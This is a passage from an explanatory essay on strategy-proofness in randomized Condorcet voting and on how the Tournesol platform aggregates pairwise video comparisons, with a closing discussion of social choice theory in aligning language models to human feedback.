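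Lederer proved that with four or more options, no rule that always elects Condorcet winners is strategy-proof, even if all voters attach the same known values to their first choice, second choice and so on. (The theorem applies to five voters or more, except six and eight.) The central argument needs only three voters, who rank x, y and z in a cycle. Each places one of these first, another second and the third last, with all other options in between. Each voter can make their second choice the Condorcet winner by moving it to the top. To ensure that nobody gains by doing this, the lottery for the honest rankings must be worth at least as much to every voter as their second choice. Suppose a second choice is worth more than the midpoint between a first and a last choice. Then the average value of x, y or z to the three voters is less than the value of a second choice, because each is first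 for one voter, second for another and last for the third. All other options are worth less than a second choice to all three voters, so no lottery can satisfy them all.

With four or more options, if a voter's second choice is worth at most halfway between their last and first choices, their second-to-last choice is worth less than halfway. Lederer then uses five voters to show that such a voter can gain by creating a cycle when their second-to-last choice would otherwise win. With three options, the second choice is also the second-to-last, so neither argument covers a value of exactly halfway.

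Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022), in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, proved that the limit also holds under Hoang's definition of preference. With four or more options, no rule that always elects Condorcet winners is strategy-proof in every election. Hoang's restriction to elections with a Condorcet winner is therefore necessary.

The definition also has an odd consequence, which Brandt and colleagues illustrate with a voter who ranks four options in the order a, b, c, d. This voter is indifferent between b for certain and a coin toss between a and d. The voter is also indifferent between that coin toss and one between b and c. Yet b for certain is clearly better than a coin toss between b and c. Still, the definition reasonably describes someone who mainly wants to avoid regretting the result.

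All these difficulties come from cycles. Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, consider elections in which the submitted ballots always produce a Condorcet winner, even when someone lies. Electing that winner is then strategy-proof, whatever values voters attach to the options. In the 15-voter example, the seven voters already support x against y, so lying cannot help x win that duel. They can only make y lose to z, which helps them only because of how the rule resolves the resulting cycle.

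### Objections to electing by chance

Hoang's method uses chance only when there is no Condorcet winner, ties aside, so the objection that luck should not decide who governs applies much less to it than to drawing a single ballot. At most one of the 189 American elections mentioned earlier would have needed a draw. Brandl and colleagues simulated electorates of 501 voters and found that no draw was necessary in about 75% of elections with five options, 48% with eleven and 31% with 21. Even with 21 options, only about three on average had any chance of winning. Real elections should need fewer draws, because random electorates of this kind produce Condorcet winners less often than real ones do.

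When a lottery is needed, the losers have a reasonable complaint. No other lottery beats the one used, but a majority always prefers some other option to the winner drawn. If the draw in the 27/31/42 election produces x, 73% of voters would have preferred z. Condorcet's procedure would have elected y, and the largest majority against y is only 58%. In an honest cycle, Hoang's method can therefore produce a result that more people object to. But it also makes false cycles less rewarding, and how much this helps depends on how often voters would try to create them. The 15-voter example requires six or seven people to know how the others will vote and to act together, which is easier in a committee than in a national election.

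The draw itself could be simple. With three candidates and no ties, Hoang's version always gives the candidates equal chances when there is a cycle, and Brandl and colleagues suggest that the public may accept equal chances more easily than unequal ones. Ranking a long list is harder. Peyre calculates that 19 candidates produce 171 duels and about 121 million billion possible rankings. A voter could use the order of the minor candidates as a signature to prove to someone else how they had voted. He thinks measures such as partial rankings and machine counting could reduce these problems. Condorcet considered his own method impractical with many candidates and suggested approval voting instead.

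## Tournesol: aggregating judgments to align a recommendation algorithm

Nobody could rank every video on YouTube, so any platform that scores them has to rely on people who have each judged only a tiny fraction of them. On Tournesol (French for "sunflower"), contributors compare videos two at a time, and the platform calculates public scores from their comparisons. Hoang and a few friends spent a year building it in their spare time, and in April 2021 they founded a non-profit association to support it.

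### Why a recommendation algorithm might need a voting rule

*A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment* (Hoang, 2018, revised 2020) set out much of the reasoning behind Tournesol before the platform existed. It starts from the reach of recommendation algorithms. According to the platform's white paper, *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021), these algorithms accounted for 70% of the billion hours of video that people watched on YouTube each day in 2019.

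A recommendation algorithm's choices depend on its objective, the quantity its designers have it maximise. Hoang warns that an algorithm that maximises viewing time may reinforce people's existing beliefs and deepen the divisions between them. Alignment therefore requires a better objective, but people disagree about what would be better, and Hoang thinks their preferences may never converge. Choosing a single objective then means combining conflicting preferences, which he identifies as a social choice problem.

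He then cites the theorems of Arrow and of Gibbard and Satterthwaite, and concludes that we should not demand too much of any rule. He gives randomized voting as an example of a sensible compromise, citing his own 2017 paper. This makes the link to his voting research explicit, although he doesn't mention the video series.

All this is compatible with letting each viewer choose an objective for their own recommendations. Hoang argues against doing so in VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*, saying that we all have a stake in what these algorithms show other people, whether or not we use social media. This is convincing for vaccines, because a video can persuade a viewer not to get vaccinated, and that viewer can then infect someone who never opens YouTube. It is much less convincing for a choice between two cookery channels. Tournesol gives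 its users some choice by letting them decide how much weight to give qualities such as reliability or entertainment.

To aggregate judgments, Hoang singled out majority judgment. People would grade possible states of the world instead of candidates, and the method could use a quantile other than the median. Like Laslier, he saw a difficulty in that a 5 from John may not mean the same as a 5 from Jane.

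Ordinary ballots would also be far too long, because an algorithm with only 20 yes-or-no settings has more than a million possible versions. Hoang was drawn to virtual democracy, in which a program learns a model of each person's preferences from a limited number of answers and then applies a voting rule to the models. Researchers had already tried it on dilemmas for self-driving cars, kidney donation and food donation. Tournesol similarly estimates each contributor's scores before combining them.

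### Volitions

Hoang does not want algorithms to just serve people's current preferences. He distinguishes these from volitions, which are what people would prefer to prefer. For example, someone may choose a cat video while wishing they preferred mathematics videos. His reasons overlap with those in the series' episode on political hooligans, and he again cites Haidt on how people defend their first reactions. The white paper also refers to *Le fabuleux chantier*, Hoang's 2019 book with the computer scientist El Mahdi El Mhamdi, when it introduces volitions.

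Hoang goes on to consider what wiser and better-informed versions of ourselves would want, since past generations accepted slavery and we probably have blind spots too. He treats this as a prediction problem with considerable uncertainty. But the people whose judgments the algorithm would predict do not exist, so nobody could check the predictions directly. Whoever controlled the predictions could overrule what people say by claiming they would say something else if they were wiser. Hoang expects people to find some of their wiser selves' judgments repellent, and he leaves open how an algorithm could earn their trust.

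Tournesol takes a more modest approach. Hoang suggests that people's answers to direct questions may be closer to their volitions than their behaviour is. On Tournesol, contributors judge whether a video should be recommended widely, rather than whether they enjoyed it. In 2021 the platform also recorded response times and slider movements so that researchers could try to identify the more thoughtful judgments.

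### From comparisons to scores on a common scale

In 2021 one formula produced both the contributors' individual scores and the public scores. By late 2022 the developers had split the process into a pipeline of steps, now called Solidago.

The pipeline begins by estimating how much to trust each account. Contributors can verify an email address from a domain where creating many fake accounts would be difficult. In 2021 these domains included those of EPFL and the World Health Organization, but not Gmail. Contributors can also vouch that another account belongs to a real person who has no other account. The pipeline spreads trust through these vouches and uses it to assign voting rights.

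Contributors then choose two videos and move a slider towards the one they think should be recommended more widely. They can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria, such as reliability and clarity. Hoang and colleagues preferred comparisons to grades because people use grading scales differently. For example, a mathematics video reviewed by very rigorous people might get a lower reliability grade than a worse video on a topic with more lenient reviewers.

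The 1952 Bradley–Terry model turns comparisons into scores. It assumes that the probability of preferring one video to another is 1/(1 + e^(−t)), where t is the first video's score minus the second's. A difference of 1 gives a probability of 73%. The program looks for scores that make the contributor's answers likely. In the 2021 version, leaving the slider in the middle had the same effect as not answering, although the contributor presumably meant that the videos were about equally good.

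*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a generalized model that fixes this. The probability of a slider position r is proportional to f(r) × e^(rt), where t is the difference between the two videos' scores and f is the distribution of answers when the scores are equal. If r runs from −1 to 1 and f is uniform, a score difference of 1 predicts an average position of 0.31. An answer of 0.2 then narrows the estimated difference, and an answer of 0 narrows it further.

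Even when contributors compare videos, though, they use the scale differently. In the 2021 data, one contributor kept the slider close to the middle, while another, le_science4all, used much more extreme positions for similar videos. In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), including Hoang, present a method called Mehestan, designed to put contributors' judgments on a common scale. They note that methods such as majority judgment and randomized Condorcet voting don't work when there are too many options for each voter to judge them all.

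An example adapted from theirs has two contributors, Farid and Gaëlle, and four videos.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farid | −3 | −2 | 0 | |
| Gaëlle | | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Farid, rescaled | −2 | 0 | 4 | |

Farid and Gaëlle have both scored videos B and C, which are 2 points apart for Farid and 4 for Gaëlle. Doubling Farid's scores and adding 4 makes the two agree on both videos. D is then 8 points above A, although neither of them scored both. Stretching each person's scores separately to run from 0 to 1 would not work, because C would get 1 from Farid, as the best video he scored, but only 0.67 from Gaëlle.

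Mehestan does this for all contributors at once. Each contributor who has scored at least two of the same videos as Farid, with different scores, in effect votes on how much to stretch his scale. A robust average limits the influence of each vote. Mehestan then shifts the scales up or down in a similar way.

Allouah and colleagues proved that if all contributors share the same opinion and differ only in the scale they use, Mehestan recovers that opinion once enough of them have scored each video. A sufficient number is 8/L times the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest differences in score, where L is the most that one contributor can change any video's score. In the example above, the largest difference is 8 and the smallest is 2, so with L = 0.1 the guarantee requires more than 1,280 contributors per video. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the guarantee requires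 more contributors when each person's influence is more tightly limited.

### The regularized median

The last step combines the contributors' rescaled scores for each video. An ordinary median resists exaggeration when there are enough honest votes, but if the only person to score a video is a troll, the median is whatever the troll chose. Allouah and colleagues therefore use a regularized median, which is the number z that minimises

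z²/(2L) + Σ |z − θₙ|

where θₙ is the score from contributor n and the sum covers everyone who scored the video.

Without the first term, this would be the ordinary median. Each contributor pulls z towards their own score with a force of 1, however far away that score is. The first term pulls z towards zero with a force of z/L. Adding one contributor adds a force of at most 1, so it moves the result by at most L.

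Suppose that L is 0.1, every honest contributor gives a video 2, and then a troll gives it −100.

| Honest contributors | Average | Median | Regularized median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | −100 | 0 → −0.1 |
| 10 | 2 → −7.3 | 2 → 2 | 1 → 0.9 |
| 50 | 2 → 0 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |

The protection also holds down the scores of videos with few reviewers. Ten people agree that the video deserves 2, but it gets only 1, and it would need 20 such people to reach 2. A good video on an obscure subject may therefore stay near zero. The 2021 formula had a similar effect. It gave more weight to contributors who had compared a video more often, and under its settings a lone contributor could raise a video to at most 0.25 after three comparisons, and never to 0.5, however many comparisons they made.

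Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan on 150 simulated voters and 300 options. The honest voters shared opinions but expressed them on different scales. Half of them never scored the best fifth of the options, and the other half never scored the worst fifth. Mehestan recovered the shared opinions well when voters scored enough options, while the ordinary median failed. When each voter scored very few options, stretching everyone's scores from 0 to 1 and taking the median worked better, because too few voters had scored the same options. Limiting L to 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when all the voters were honest, and helped considerably when some were malicious.

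Real voters disagree about more than scale. The researchers conjecture that no method that limits individual influence in this way can always recover an opinion shared by a majority but not by everyone. If they are right, protecting against trolls conflicts to some extent with majority rule.

They also leave open whether Mehestan is strategy-proof. Hoang and colleagues claimed only that the 2021 formula was approximately strategy-proof. Theorems about medians assume that a voter can change one score at a time, but a comparison on Tournesol affects the scores of two videos.

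### Participation and data

In May 2021, early in the project, a few contributors had supplied most of the comparisons, and many videos had only weak links to the rest. Contributors also mostly compared videos they already considered worth recommending. The rankings depended noticeably on the settings of the formula, because some videos had many more comparisons than others. These statistics don't show whether the top videos are any better. Independent specialists could test that by judging videos without knowing their scores.

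In 2022 Hoang told VentureBeat that lack of data was by far Tournesol's main limitation. The shortage seems to have lasted. Tournesol's browser extension displays recommendations on YouTube and makes it easier to contribute. Its Firefox page lists 1,968 users, a figure that leaves out people who use Chrome or only the website, and some users of the extension may never compare anything. Tournesol updated the extension in May 2026 and was still appealing for "a very large panel of citizens".

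One way to get more data is to ask for ordinary ratings, which take less effort than comparisons. But many good videos may get the highest rating, which makes them impossible to tell apart by ratings alone. Fageot and colleagues, again including Hoang, combine the two methods by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary video whose score the model also estimates. They found that, for the same total effort, using both can work better than using either alone when the order of the best videos matters most and the system directs comparisons towards those videos. So ratings, which Tournesol originally avoided, may be useful for a first sorting.

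### Fake accounts, self-selection and majority error

The limit on each contributor's influence protects the scores only if each account belongs to a different person. With L = 0.1, 20 fake accounts could move a video's score by as much as 2. Facebook removed 15 billion fake accounts in two years, according to Allouah and colleagues, so any platform that becomes influential faces this threat. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that no algorithm can protect against a majority of malicious sources, so they put a lot of effort into verifying accounts.

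But email verification excludes most potential contributors, as they also admit, and it favours people at universities and other recognised institutions. Stricter checks can therefore make the contributors less representative. Vouching could widen access, but an attacker with one trusted account could vouch for others.

Even without fake accounts, the people who take part are not a random sample. VentureBeat points out that supporters of a cause have more reason to sign up, and that some communities may never hear of the platform. Hoang and colleagues expected young, technologically skilled men to be overrepresented and considered giving more voting rights to members of underrepresented groups. This would correct imbalances in the characteristics that contributors report, but not any difference in opinion between, for example, the older women who join and those who don't.

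VentureBeat also cites research on Reddit in which a single extra upvote set off a snowball effect. Tournesol hides other people's comparisons while a contributor makes their own. But in 2021 the browser extension already displayed public scores beside YouTube videos, so contributors could see a video's score before judging it.

A large and representative group can still be wrong, as Condorcet's jury theorem showed in 1785. If 101 people vote independently on a factual question and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, that falls to about 2%. When a misconception is widespread, adding more contributors makes a wrong result more likely.

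Hoang and colleagues propose giving experts more voting rights on subjects such as vaccination and climate change. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush, whose 1982 work they cite, showed that the best weight for an independent voter is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's chance of being right. An expert who is right 90% of the time should therefore count about as much as five people who are right 60% of the time. Estimating p is difficult on subjects where people dispute who the experts are. The rule also applies only to questions with a correct answer, such as whether a video's claims about vaccines are true, but whether that video deserves more attention than one about poverty depends partly on values.

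Accurate scores would still have to influence the algorithms people use. Hoang expected that persuading large companies to adopt the scores would be a huge challenge. If a company did adopt them, video makers would have a reason to produce whatever wins comparisons, whether or not it helped viewers. This is an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it. Hoang and colleagues consider the hardest problem on their list to be using the scores for alignment while avoiding this effect.

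### Should alignment aim at preferences?

Language models raise the same problem of disagreement. Developers commonly collect people's judgments of possible answers, fit a scoring function to this feedback, and train the model to produce answers that score well. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), a position paper by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, proposes using social choice theory to decide who should give feedback, what kind they should give and how to combine it.

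A developer who ignores these questions still needs a voting rule. Suppose they pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single Bradley–Terry model. If each pair of options appears equally often, the model ranks the options by total wins, which is Borda's method. In Massart's election with five candidates, this would put B first, although a majority prefers C to B. Tournesol instead estimates each contributor's scores separately and then combines them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of this research, describes conditions under which alignment methods provably violate requirements from voting theory. It also cautions that classical social choice theory leaves out some distinctive features of alignment.

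Monotonicity, the requirement that extra support never hurt an option, can also fail in AI training. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) observed that training a model on a preference for answer y over answer z can make the model less likely to produce y. For instance, y's probability might fall from 10% to 8% while z's falls from 10% to 4%. The model has correctly learned to favour y over z, but some third answer has become more likely. The researchers, including Hoang, proved that common training methods still satisfy a weaker, local form of monotonicity under mild assumptions.

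In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to aligning AI with preferences at all. They deny that preferences adequately represent human values, or that rationality means only maximizing the satisfaction of preferences. They would instead align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and have everyone with a stake negotiate those standards.

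Hoang's concept of volitions partly answers this objection, since he also rejects current preferences as the target. But a volition is still a preference about preferences, and someone can think that a news programme ought to be accurate without wanting to want accurate news. Tournesol's questions are closer to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, because contributors who judge whether a video is reliable or clear are applying a standard for what a recommendation algorithm should promote.

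Negotiation still requires preference aggregation, however. If the negotiators have to agree unanimously, any of them can block a standard. Otherwise, they need another rule for deciding. Even people who agree that an algorithm should promote reliable videos will disagree about which videos are reliable.
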